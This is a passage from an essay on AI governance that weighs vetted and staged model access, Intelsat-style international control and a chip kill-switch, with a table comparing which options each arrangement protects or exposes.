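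Vetting also gives a company power over its applicants. A hospital that Anthropic turned down would have to defend itself with a weaker tool and might never learn why it was rejected. The company itself always has the strongest version, often before anyone else knows it exists. Zuckerberg considers labs keeping powerful models to themselves the most dangerous scenario, and Davidson and his co-authors describe exclusive access as one route to a coup. Releasing every new model to the public a few months late may be harmless while progress is slow, but the delay may be decisive once AI can improve itself.

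Governments could divide control. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill are wary of a single international AI project and prefer something closer to Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built a satellite network in the 1960s. An international body would set the terms, and several competing companies would develop the AI under contract. Buterin's all-or-nothing switch for AI chips would divide power differently, because the bodies that controlled it could delay AI development but could not choose how anyone used the chips.

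| Arrangement | Options it protects | Options it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | Slowing down, and keeping what any one person could destroy | Anything the controller opposes, including replacing the controller |
| Loyal assistants hosted by a few providers | Different ways of life, and withdrawing a dangerous service | Slowing down if the providers race, and anything they jointly oppose |
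| Loyal assistants on people's own machines | Dissent, and independence from any provider | Joint restraint, and recalling a dangerous model |
| Staged and vetted access | Time to prepare defences, and wider release later | Equal power between those with early access and everyone else |

The last arrangement exposes less than the others only if the early access is temporary. A company that has to justify every release can keep finding reasons to wait, and each delay preserves the company's advantage. If restrictions expired after a fixed time unless an independent body renewed them, the company would have to justify keeping the public out. This rule would suit hosted services better than downloadable models, which would still be risky to release because nobody could recall the weights.
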